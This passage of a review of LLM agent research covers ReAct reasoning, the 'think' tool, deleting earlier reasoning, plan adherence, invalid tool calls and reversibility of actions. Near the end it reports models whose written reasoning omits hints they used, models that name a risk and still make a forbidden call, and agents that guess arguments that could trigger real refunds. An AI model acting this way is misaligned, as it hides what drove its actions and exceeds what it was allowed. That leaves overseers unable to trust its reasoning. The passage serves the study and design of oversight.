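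The finding doesn't hold in every environment. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science tasks, the smallest Llama model succeeded 14.2% of the time without thoughts, 14.7% with a plan at the start and 27.5% with ReAct. GPT-4o again did about equally well with an initial plan and with ReAct, at 55.0% and 55.9%. A weaker model may need to keep reasoning as results come in, where a stronger one can manage with a plan and its own reading of the results.

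ReflAct's results contradict the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. A ReflAct agent writes a thought before each action, as a ReAct agent does, but the thought states the agent's situation and goal. ReflAct beat ReAct with every model tested. One failed ReAct run shows the kind of error ReflAct aims to prevent. The agent was looking for a bar of soap, found a bottle of soap in a cabinet and put it back, then tried to return to the same cabinet to look for the bar. When the researchers had it state its situation and goal at that point, it went somewhere else and succeeded. ReflAct's gain over ReAct may not come from the instruction alone, because the researchers also changed the worked example to match the new kind of thought.

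Kim and colleagues calculated the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's next action, which is high when many actions are about equally likely and low when one dominates. It averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. This suggests that bad thoughts do harm because the model mostly follows its last thought, which can override correct information earlier in the context. GPT-4o solved some games without thoughts but failed them with thoughts.

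Models trained to reason at length may depend less on a prompt format that includes thoughts. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) removed the thoughts on 55 ALFWorld games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then completed six fewer games, and its success rate fell from 94.55% to 83.64%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers whatever the prompt format, completed only two fewer.

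Neither study repeated the tests that used the placebo, the synonyms or the exemplars from different types of task, and neither measured how often an invalid action followed a thought. They don't show whether the performance of newer models still collapses when both exemplars are unrelated to the task. This question matters less than it did because many current agents work from tool schemas and written instructions, without solved examples.

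### τ-bench and the "think" tool

Unlike ALFWorld, the customer-service benchmark τ-bench has customers and rules about what the agent may do. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and exchanges. The benchmark covers an online shop and an airline, and the airline's policy is harder to follow.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) used τ-bench to test a new place for thoughts, inside a tool call. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a tool called `think`, whose only argument is text. According to the description given to the model, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database". Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, pointed out that the tool does nothing. A call to it only adds the text to the context, as a thought does in ReAct.

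Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a built-in feature called extended thinking. As Anthropic described it at the time, this reasoning took place before the model began its response, while the tool let the model stop and think once it had new results. The airline experiment compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Airline result |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 37.0% |
| Extended thinking alone | Similar to the tool alone |
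| `think` tool alone | Better than neither feature, but well below the last row |
| `think` tool with added instructions | 57.0% |

The added instructions gave examples of how to reason about airline requests, including how to break down the rules and check that the agent had all the information it needed. Much of the 20-point gain depended on these instructions, since the tool alone fell far short of the best result. Anthropic did not test the same instructions without the tool, so they might have helped almost as much on their own.

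The 2024 results partly resemble this pattern. Reasoning before the response and reasoning between calls gave similar scores, while guidance written for the specific task made a large difference. Anthropic's instructions described the kind of request the agent would face, much as ReAct's exemplars showed the kind of game the agent would play.

In the shop domain, the tool raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2% with no added instructions. The gains in both domains persisted when the agent had to succeed on every one of up to five runs (pass^k), so it also became more consistent. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the tool improved results by an average of 1.6%, based on 30 runs with it and 144 without. Anthropic found no benefit on tasks that needed only one tool call or several independent calls, or that had few rules to follow.

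In December 2025, Anthropic revised its advice and now recommends extended thinking over a separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved since its release. Docker's *Think Tool*, a documentation page for its agent software, also describes such a tool as unnecessary for models that can reason internally. Models are now trained to do the reasoning that was first elicited by prompts and later by a tool.

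### Keeping earlier reasoning

Once a model reasons before each call without being prompted to, developers must choose whether the program keeps that reasoning in the context for later steps or deletes it and keeps only the calls and their results.

Let *r*ₜ be the reasoning that the model writes before action *a*ₜ. If the program keeps this reasoning, the next context is *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁). If the program deletes it, the next context is *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁). The model still reasons before it acts in both cases, so comparing them tests whether keeping old reasoning helps, but not whether reasoning between actions helps at all.

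MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, published such a comparison a week after it launched its M2 model. Many developers had connected the model to programs that dropped its reasoning, and the company wanted them to stop. The table gives M2's scores:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87.0 | 64.0 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
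| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

Deleting M2's earlier reasoning lowered its score by 23 points on τ²-bench but by only about two on software repair. MiniMax attributes the losses to the model having to work out its plans and partial conclusions again at every step.

M2 may also do worse without its earlier reasoning partly because the format is unfamiliar, even when the deleted text contained nothing it needed. According to MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company trained M2 on examples in which reasoning, actions and observations alternate. A context without the earlier reasoning looks unlike those examples.

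OpenAI found a smaller effect. Its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 recommended the Responses API, an interface that keeps the model's reasoning from one tool call to the next. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the guide reported that switching to this interface and passing on earlier reasoning raised GPT-5's score on τ-bench's shop tasks from 73.9% to 78.2%, or about five more successes in 115 tasks. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between calls, also found that keeping the reasoning improved results on all seven benchmarks.

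OpenAI has since made this arrangement harder to avoid. Its guide *Using GPT-6.2* states that its newest models can call tools only through the Responses API. If a developer's program edits earlier parts of the conversation, the API drops the affected reasoning. According to the guide, answers may get worse and the model may use more tokens repeating earlier work.

These comparisons come from developers who trained the models and recommend keeping the reasoning. They are still useful because the same model does the same tasks in both conditions. However, each model's training may have made it dependent on its earlier reasoning.

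### Independent tests in 2026

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, tested whether the effect is general. They ran eight open models on conversations from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, in which a user makes two to eight requests in a row. In one condition, the program deleted the reasoning from all earlier requests. It always kept the reasoning for the current request, which may involve several tool calls, because some providers reject conversations without it. Each model did either 794 or 200 tasks, three times per condition. Success rates are in percent:

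| Model | Reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Deleting the models' old reasoning made performance collapse in two of them, barely affected most of the others, and slightly helped two. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since three of the models have 32 billion parameters and performance collapsed in only one of those. Li and colleagues suspect differences in training. That would fit the idea that some models have learned to rely on their old reasoning and others to work without it.

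Qwen3-32B seems to belong to the second group. In a separate test on 200 tasks, the researchers deleted 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its earlier reasoning, and its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5%.

However, a model can need many more calls even when its success rate is stable. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded in six calls with its reasoning kept and needed 410 without it. R1-Distill-14B's overall score rose, but the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself. When the program deleted only the first 40% of its reasoning, the share of sessions in which it repeated an identical call rose from 17% to 66%, and in one session it listed the same directory 418 times.

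The study also shows that small tests can mislead. In an earlier trial with 40 tasks, deletion appeared to lower GLM-Z1-32B's score by ten points. Over the full set, the measured difference was 1.3 points, and the true difference could be zero. The smaller differences in the 2024 ALFWorld experiment may also be unreliable, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games each.

Li and colleagues left the current request alone, so they did not test deletion between one tool call and the next. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, did. They gave two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model for both. A program deleted reasoning, tool results or both, either immediately or once they were two steps old. The table gives the number of tasks solved when it deleted everything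 of one kind:

| Deleted text | Mini-SWE-agent | Trae agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning, after two steps | 74 | 72 |
| All reasoning, immediately | 75 | 77 |
| All tool results, after two steps | 69 | 70 |
| All tool results, immediately | 14 | 0 |

These agents depended far more on tool results than on their earlier reasoning. They could still solve tasks when they lost that reasoning, even before the next call, but they did very badly when they lost every tool result before they could read it.

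The agents had to compensate when all their reasoning was deleted immediately. The median run became 105% longer for Mini-SWE-agent and 35% longer for Trae agent. Both agents reread files nearly twice as often. They also wrote much more reasoning at each step, apparently to replace what they had lost. When deletion was delayed by two steps, runs did not become significantly longer.

Deleting old reasoning didn't save money either, because it interferes with prompt caching. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues priced cached tokens at a tenth of new ones and estimated that every version of delayed deletion cost more than deleting nothing.

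Outside tool use, keeping earlier reasoning can hurt performance. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average score in social role-play, emotional support and persuading someone to donate to charity, and raised it only in bargaining.

### When a thought becomes replaceable

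In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results. They argue that a thought matters most while its conclusion is recorded nowhere else. Once the agent has written the conclusion into a file, code or a tool call, the original thought becomes easier to replace.

One experiment ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 260 long tasks in programming, office work, security and web use. After each step, a second model rated the blocks of reasoning by how predictable they were, and a program deleted the most predictable 80% but kept all actions and tool results. With these deletions, the average task score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens.

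The researchers then found that when a deleted plan or conclusion had existed only in the reasoning, the agent later had to work something out again, reason further or make a new plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the information also existed elsewhere. In smaller controlled tests, keeping only the latest reasoning gave the same score as keeping all of it, but deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score. Clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code did not change the final score.

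The refund task has the same structure. After `list_orders`, the agent writes that B is cheaper and that it should check B's delivery. Until it makes the call, that decision exists only in the thought, and deleting the thought would force the agent to compare the prices again. The `get_delivery` call for order B then records the choice, and the two prices are still in the earlier result. After that call, the program could delete the thought with little risk, provided the model can work without its old reasoning.

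## Whether agents follow the plans they write

An agent can often work without its old reasoning once the conclusions are recorded elsewhere. A plan is harder to discard, because the agent writes it at the start and may need it many steps later. Developers often put a plan in the context and expect the agent to follow it, and a person may approve the plan before the agent carries it out.

Oota and colleagues tested whether agents keep to their plans. They compared plain ReAct, ReAct with a plan in the context, and control programs that enforce a plan. They used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks: ALFWorld (a household game), SWE-bench Verified (software tasks), and Mind2Web and WebArena (multi-step tasks on websites).

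### Four planning modes

When the agent plans, the model first chooses one of four modes:

- Predefined: the model writes a complete list of steps, which stays fixed.
- Sequential: the executor carries out one step at a time, and a planner may revise the remaining steps after each result.
- Hierarchical: the model splits the task into subgoals, splits those further where necessary, and passes the smallest pieces to separate workers. ADaPT was a forerunner, although it split a task only after an attempt had failed.
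- Search: the model writes up to four competing plans, the program runs each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run.

With enforcement, each mode has its own control program, which decides what the executor works on next.

### Matching planned steps to actions

The researchers wrote a rule-based checker to find out whether the ReAct loop kept to a plan. It discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then looks for an action of the right kind on the right object for each remaining step. The agent may do other things in between, but the plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step in order.

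In one ALFWorld game, the agent's plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent had to visit two countertops to find the mug, then did the remaining steps in order. The checker counts this run as following the plan because the extra visit doesn't change the order of the planned steps. If the mug had been on a shelf, the agent could have solved the game without following its plan, which was to get the mug from a countertop.

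People also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two annotators read 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71, a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The checker's kappa with each annotator was 0.31 and 0.34, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The results below are therefore rough estimates.

### Longer plans and broken plans

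The table gives the percentage of runs in which the ReAct loop kept to its plan, as a range over the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0.0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

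The paper's text gives the overall range for the first three benchmarks as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. It also attributes the better results on WebArena to plans that averaged fewer than four steps, but the paper's table lists averages of 5.1 to 6.7. Those plans were not much shorter than the ones on ALFWorld, so plan length can't explain most of the difference in results.

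Part of the decline with length comes from the all-or-nothing rule, since a longer plan has more steps that can fail to match. DeepSeek-V4 kept to 36.7% of its four- and five-step plans on ALFWorld. If every step had the same independent chance of matching, it would keep to about 23.5% of its six- and seven-step plans. It kept to 21.4%, only slightly less than the rule alone would predict. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts about 36%, but the actual figure was 4.8%, so Gemma had more trouble with longer plans than the rule can explain.

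The checker is also too strict about sequential plans, which made up most of DeepSeek-V4's plans on ALFWorld. The sequential mode lets the agent revise its remaining steps, but the checker compares the agent's actions only with the original list. An agent that changed its plan for a good reason would therefore count as having broken the original plan.

Agents kept to hierarchical plans on ALFWorld only 0.8% to 11.4% of the time, depending on the model. However, these plans averaged nine or ten steps, about twice as many as the sequential ones, so the nested structure may not be the cause.

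### Success with an enforced plan

Enforcement made a large difference on ALFWorld and a small one on SWE-bench. These are DeepSeek-V4's success rates, in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| ReAct with a plan in the context | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Enforced, predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Enforced, sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Enforced, hierarchical | 84.0 | **44.2** |
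| Enforced, search | **91.8** | 40.0 |
| Enforced, model chooses the mode | 72.1 | 41.5 |

The abstract's eight-point gain on SWE-bench is for the best enforced mode compared with a plan in the context. Compared with plain ReAct, the gain is about six points. Enforcement can also lower the success rate. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 45.5% of tasks with plain ReAct, 37.2% with an enforced predefined plan and 38.9% with an enforced sequential one.

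Plan quality doesn't explain these differences. A judge model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how the run went. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary ReAct loop averaged 2.84, and those for search averaged 2.53, although search succeeded almost twice as often. Ratings also predicted success poorly across individual games, with a correlation never stronger than 0.181. Many of the averages were close to the maximum, so the ratings may not have varied enough to show a stronger link.

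### What the control programs enforced

Even when a plan was "enforced", the agent could depart from its steps. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the executors for predefined, hierarchical and search plans received each step or plan as "a HINT", with instructions to ignore it if it didn't match what the task needed. The control program fixed the order in which it handed out the steps, but not how the model responded to each one.

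Oota and colleagues counted these runs as faithful by design and did not apply the checker to them. The study doesn't show that enforcement raised the share of kept plans from 27% to 100%, because the two figures would measure different things.

The agents often left enforced plans unfinished, too. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans for ALFWorld had 13.1 steps on average, of which the agent completed 10.4. It completed the whole plan in 37% of games but solved 84% of them. On SWE-bench, it completed about two of nearly 14 steps within the limits on each run, yet hierarchical planning had the highest success rate there. Some of the unfinished steps may have been impossible, since one published plan included running the project's tests, which the environment blocked.

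So the gains probably don't come from following a good plan strictly. The control program may help in other ways, for example by giving the model one small goal at a time and repeating the original task alongside it. Hierarchical planning and search also generally used more model calls and tokens than the other methods, which may explain some of the gains. The experiments don't separate these causes.

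### Retries and the choice of mode

Search has an advantage over plain ReAct because it gets several attempts per task, 3.35 on average. When plain ReAct was run three times per task and the same kind of judge picked one run, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% to 52.6%. Counting a game as solved if any of the three runs solved it raises the rate to 60.0%, still far below the 91.8% for search. On SWE-bench, however, three ReAct runs with a judge did slightly better than search (41.0% to 40.0%).

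Most of the apparent benefit of matching the mode to the task comes from having more attempts. With the best of the four modes chosen for each task in hindsight, DeepSeek-V4 would solve 95.3% of the ALFWorld games and 55.2% of the SWE-bench tasks, but this gives it four attempts at each task. Three runs of the best single mode, with a task counted as solved if any run solved it, reached 97.8% and 53.8%.

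The models were also poor at choosing a mode. When the researchers randomly reassigned DeepSeek-V4's choices among the ALFWorld games, the expected success rate was 74.5%, compared with 72.1% for the actual choices. No model reliably beat random reassignment on any benchmark. A developer would usually get better results by testing the modes and using the best one for every task.

### What a comparison with no plan can show

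Giving DeepSeek-V4 a plan raised its success on ALFWorld by only four points. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows why such a small gain doesn't imply that the agent mostly ignored the plan.

One experiment used tasks in which an agent could look up either of two useful records first, such as two of a customer's orders. One plan put record A first, a second plan differed only in putting record B first, and a third condition had no plan. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan.

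Removing the A-first plan therefore changed the agent's choice by only six points, but replacing it with the B-first plan changed it by about 91. If *p* is the chance of looking up A first, the two effects are related as follows:

*p*(A plan) − *p*(B plan) = [*p*(A plan) − *p*(no plan)] + [*p*(no plan) − *p*(B plan)]

The measured values give 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6. The agent responded strongly to the plan, but the A-first plan specified what the agent would usually have done anyway. A plan that a model writes for itself is probably also close to its default behaviour, so removing the plan may change little even if the agent follows it closely.

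An agent's default choice can also depend on trivial details. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed a tool's list of a customer's orders. Without a plan, Luna went from choosing A first 96.7% of the time to never choosing it first, because A was now at the bottom of the list. Switching plans changed that rate by 100 percentage points with either list order.

These results cover one early choice, made with the plan still in the context. A single sentence stating the priority often worked about as well as a full plan, so the experiment provides little evidence on the value of planning several steps ahead. A plan can also strongly affect what an agent does next without making it more likely to finish the task. In 1,080 complete runs, plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan, and none of the differences on the customer-service tasks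 was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Revising a plan and losing track of it

An agent may leave its plan because an observation showed that the plan was wrong, or because it lost track. In the refund task, suppose the plan is to check the delivery date of the cheaper order, but `list_orders` shows that the customer cancelled that order. The agent should change its plan. If it instead reads a long returns policy and then checks whether *any* order was late, it has lost track. A checker that only compares actions with the original steps would treat both cases alike.

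Some evaluations allow for changes to the plan. The scoring guide in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives full marks to an agent that had to replan and then followed the new plan exactly. But the person or model scoring the agent still has to decide whether it needed to replan.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this question, analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study scored each run on the share of phases it included (*P*), the share that first appeared in the right order (*O*), and a measure that falls when the agent adds phases outside the plan (*F*). The overall score is (*P* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3). An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops gets *P* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5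 and *F* = 1, for a score of about 0.63.

GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test when a bug was easy and followed the plan more closely when the bug was hard. This looks like a sensible adjustment, so a low score for following the plan isn't always a bad sign. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be chance. For two of the other models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones.

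Another experiment repeated the plan in the context every five steps. Success rates improved for all four models, and DeepSeek-V3 also kept to the plan more closely. An agent that returns to its plan after a reminder had probably lost track of it, because a reminder should not remove a good reason for leaving the plan.

However, better compliance helps only if the plan is good. Liu and colleagues found that a plan with a missing phase could produce worse results than no plan. Even with the standard plan, each model failed to fix a few bugs that it fixed without a plan. In the cases the researchers read, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

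In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether a plan's effect on a model's internal activity fades. They replayed ALFWorld runs with and without the exchange in which Llama-3.1-70B had written its plan, and compared the model's internal activity just before each action. The difference, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. This doesn't prove that the model forgot the plan, because the two histories also differed in length and the replayed thoughts could repeat parts of the plan. In a smaller test with a Qwen3 model, the difference grew over time.

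Keeping the plan in the context may not be enough. In a separate test, Llama solved 56.7% of ALFWorld runs with its full history and 22.0% when a program kept only the system prompt and the last four messages. When the program also kept the plan, Llama solved 20.7%. The agent apparently needed a record of what it had already seen and done, which the plan could not replace.

An old note can mislead the agent. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents on moving files that background events could lock or unlock. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without new reasoning, it tried to move the locked file in 31 of these cases with the note in its context and in 10 without it. With the note and new reasoning before the action, it tried in 21. A reminder of an old plan could do similar harm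 if the agent doesn't check the plan against what has happened since.

### Whether written reasoning drives the action

Reading an agent's thoughts as well as its plan helps a supervisor only if those thoughts affect what the agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by swapping reasoning between two nearly identical histories, one in which a file was locked and one in which it was unlocked. With its original reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. The reasoning written for the unlocked version led it to move the file in 43 of them, even though the context still showed that the file was locked.

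The model seemed to follow the conclusion of the reasoning more than the facts in it. Changing only the statements about the lock changed the decision to move the file in just one pair. When the file's lock had changed during the task, swapping the reasoning still altered what Qwen3-8B did but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

A poker experiment shows more clearly where models' actions depart from their reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models estimate their chance of winning a hand, state a betting rule, announce a decision and then act. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its announced decision only 0.7% of the time. But in 218 of 1,928 decisions, the announcement contradicted the model's own rule and estimates. In one case, its rule and estimates required a raise, but it decided only to call because the hand seemed weak. Nearly all of these errors were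 on the cautious side. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut their rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

How the decision was read mattered even more. When Wang used a program to infer Haiku's decision from its free text, the apparent mismatch between decision and action was 26.4%, mostly because the program picked up an option that the model had mentioned but rejected. A supervisor who wants to compare an agent's intentions with its actions should therefore ask for the decision in a fixed format.

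Reasoning can influence an action but omit other things that influenced it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which models used hints in their prompts but mentioned them in fewer than 20% of cases. It also describes a warning sign in which a model names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. An agent's thoughts therefore don't reliably show whether a risk exists or whether the agent will avoid it.

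### What a supervisor approves

A supervisor can approve a plan, but nothing in an ordinary ReAct loop makes the agent follow it, and the agent is especially likely to miss a step in a longer plan. A control program can give an executor the steps in order, but the executor may still ignore their instructions. The supervisor may also approve the plan before the agent has the facts it needs. For example, "Refund the cheaper order if it was late" doesn't identify an order or an amount until the agent has looked up the prices and dates.

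It is safer for the supervisor to approve the plan and any payment separately. The supervisor can approve the plan to confirm that the agent has understood the request. Before any refund, the program can pause and show the exact call and the prices and delivery dates that the tools returned. If the agent asks to refund order A, the supervisor can see that A cost $40 and B cost $25, even if the agent wrote in its latest thought that A was the cheaper order.

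Changes to an approved plan also need a rule. If every change needs approval, the supervisor will spend much of the time on harmless ones, such as looking in a second place for a missing record, but if none does, the original approval could cover a quite different plan. One workable compromise is to let the agent revise its lookups freely but require a new approval when it adds a payment, changes the recipient or amount, or drops a condition such as "only if late". The program can detect a new payment or a changed amount from the tool calls, but it can detect a dropped condition only if the plan states it in a form the program can check, which ordinary prose doesn't provide.

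## Whether every tool call in a sequence can run

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still write a call that the software cannot carry out. It might pass an order number it has never looked up, or try to edit a file that doesn't exist. Benchmarks that score only the final outcome give a full score to an agent that makes several such calls and then corrects its mistakes.

In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure whether an agent succeeds, how far it gets through a sequence of calls before its first invalid one, and how often it succeeds despite making one.

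### Executable prefixes

A call is executable if the tool is available, the arguments fit its schema, the tool's preconditions hold when the call is made, and every value the call refers to already exists and has the right type. A prefix, meaning the first *k* calls of a run, is executable only if all *k* calls are. One non-executable call therefore makes every prefix that includes it non-executable, even if the later calls work.

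Suppose that in the refund task order B had arrived late, so the shop owes the customer $25. An agent that guesses an order number might produce this run:

| Call | Result | Valid call? | Executable prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund[1002]` | Rejected: no such order | No | No |
| `list_orders[]` | A: $40. B: $25. | Yes | No |
| `get_delivery[B]` | Promised 3 May, delivered 5 May | Yes | No |
| `refund[B]` | $25 paid back | Yes | No |

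The customer gets the right refund, so a check of the final database can't distinguish this run from one that looked up the orders first. Three measures can:

- First-error depth is the position of the first invalid call, which is 1 here. A run of *T* calls with no invalid call gets *T* + 1.
- The trajectory executability rate (TER) is the share of runs with no invalid call.
- The recovery rate is the share of runs that succeed among those with at least one invalid call.

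The researchers also calculate the fraction of each run's calls that came before the first invalid one, (first-error depth − 1) / *T*, and average it across runs. The run above scores 0. If only its fourth call had been invalid, it would score 3/4.

A program computes all of this by replaying the calls in the benchmark's environment, without using a model as a judge. It doesn't compare the calls to a single correct sequence, so an agent can use any sequence that works.

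### Four agents and three benchmarks

Rezaeian and colleagues compared four agents, all of which act through a ReAct loop:

1. Plain ReAct has no separate plan.
2. With an unenforced plan, the model writes a plan first, but nothing holds the agent to it.
3. Plan-conditioned ReAct receives the plan as an explicit instruction to guide its actions.
4. With a checked plan, a model first looks for missing tools, bad arguments, unmet preconditions and values that no earlier step supplies. If it finds a fault, the planner revises the plan, up to a limit of five versions. The agent then receives the approved plan in the same way as plan-conditioned ReAct.

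The agents did 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and 200 from ToolSandbox, where tools change a shared state and a simulated user takes part. They also did all 164 airline and retail tasks in τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Each agent ran once per task with each of three models. These are the BFCL results for GPT-5.4:

| Agent | Runs with no invalid call (TER) | Recovery rate | Success |
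|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Unenforced plan | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Plan-conditioned ReAct | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Checked plan | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last two agents succeeded equally often, but more than half of the plan-conditioned agent's runs contained an invalid call, compared with 6% for the agent with a checked plan. On ToolSandbox with GPT-5.4, the plan-conditioned agent succeeded more often (69% to 63%), but only 48% of its runs were free of invalid calls, compared with 94% for the agent with a checked plan.

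An unchecked plan probably does this because the model writes it before looking anything up. The plan may contain guessed values, which an agent told to follow the plan passes to the tools.

Plain ReAct made an invalid call in 61 BFCL runs and never recovered, while the plan-conditioned agent recovered in 88% of its runs with an invalid call. The gap was smaller on ToolSandbox, where plain ReAct recovered in 27% of such runs and the plan-conditioned agent in 73%. Timing may be part of the reason. The published averages imply that the plan-conditioned agent made its first invalid call about 13% of the way through a run, compared with about 44% for plain ReAct. An earlier mistake leaves more time for a lookup and a second try, but timing alone is unlikely to account for the gap on BFCL.

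### What recovery adds to success

Let *q* be the TER, *s* the success rate of runs with no invalid call, and *r* the recovery rate. Runs without an invalid call make up a share *q* of the total, and a fraction *s* of them succeed. The other runs make up a share 1 − *q*, and a fraction *r* of those succeed. Therefore:

success = *q* · *s* + (1 − *q*) · *r*

The second term can account for most of the success rate, as it did in the plan-conditioned agent's BFCL runs with Llama-4 Maverick. Only 10 of 200 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 recovered and succeeded. So *q* = 0.05, *s* = 1 and *r* ≈ 0.726, and the success rate was 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 ≈ 0.74. An invalid call occurred in 93% of the successful runs. The checked plan had a similar success rate with this model, 79%, but 88% of its runs had no invalid call.

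The formula also shows why invalid calls may barely affect the success rate. If *s* and *r* stay fixed, raising *q* by one percentage point raises the success rate by *s* − *r* points. For the plan-conditioned agent with GPT-5.4, *s* was close to 1 and *r* was 0.88, so removing every invalid call would have raised the success rate by only about six points.

### When a call can't be taken back

In the refund example, the guess did no harm because the shop had no order 1002. If the number had belonged to a real order, the shop might have accepted the call and paid the refund, and getting the money back is much harder than retrying a rejected call. Frequent invalid calls are a warning sign even when the agent recovers from all of them, because an agent that guesses will sometimes guess something the software accepts.

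*Revisable by Design* makes the underlying distinction between an agent's context and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest text, but can reverse changes to the world only for some actions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a rule for each:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
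|---|---|---|
| No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
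| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if the system has a full record of that state, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log of what happened meets at most the first of these conditions.

A mistaken $40 refund stops meeting the third condition once the customer sees the payment. The shop could charge the card again, but the customer may dispute it, so a second charge is at most compensation. *Task-State Governance* (2026) goes further and counts completed financial settlements as irreversible.

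An undo command can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then a person edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four test files. A program that merged the versions kept the later edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person.

The classes are hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and one of them then reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter. Asking permission also interrupts ordinary tasks. In 1,209 recorded runs of such tasks, one version of the rules would have paused the agent about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause.

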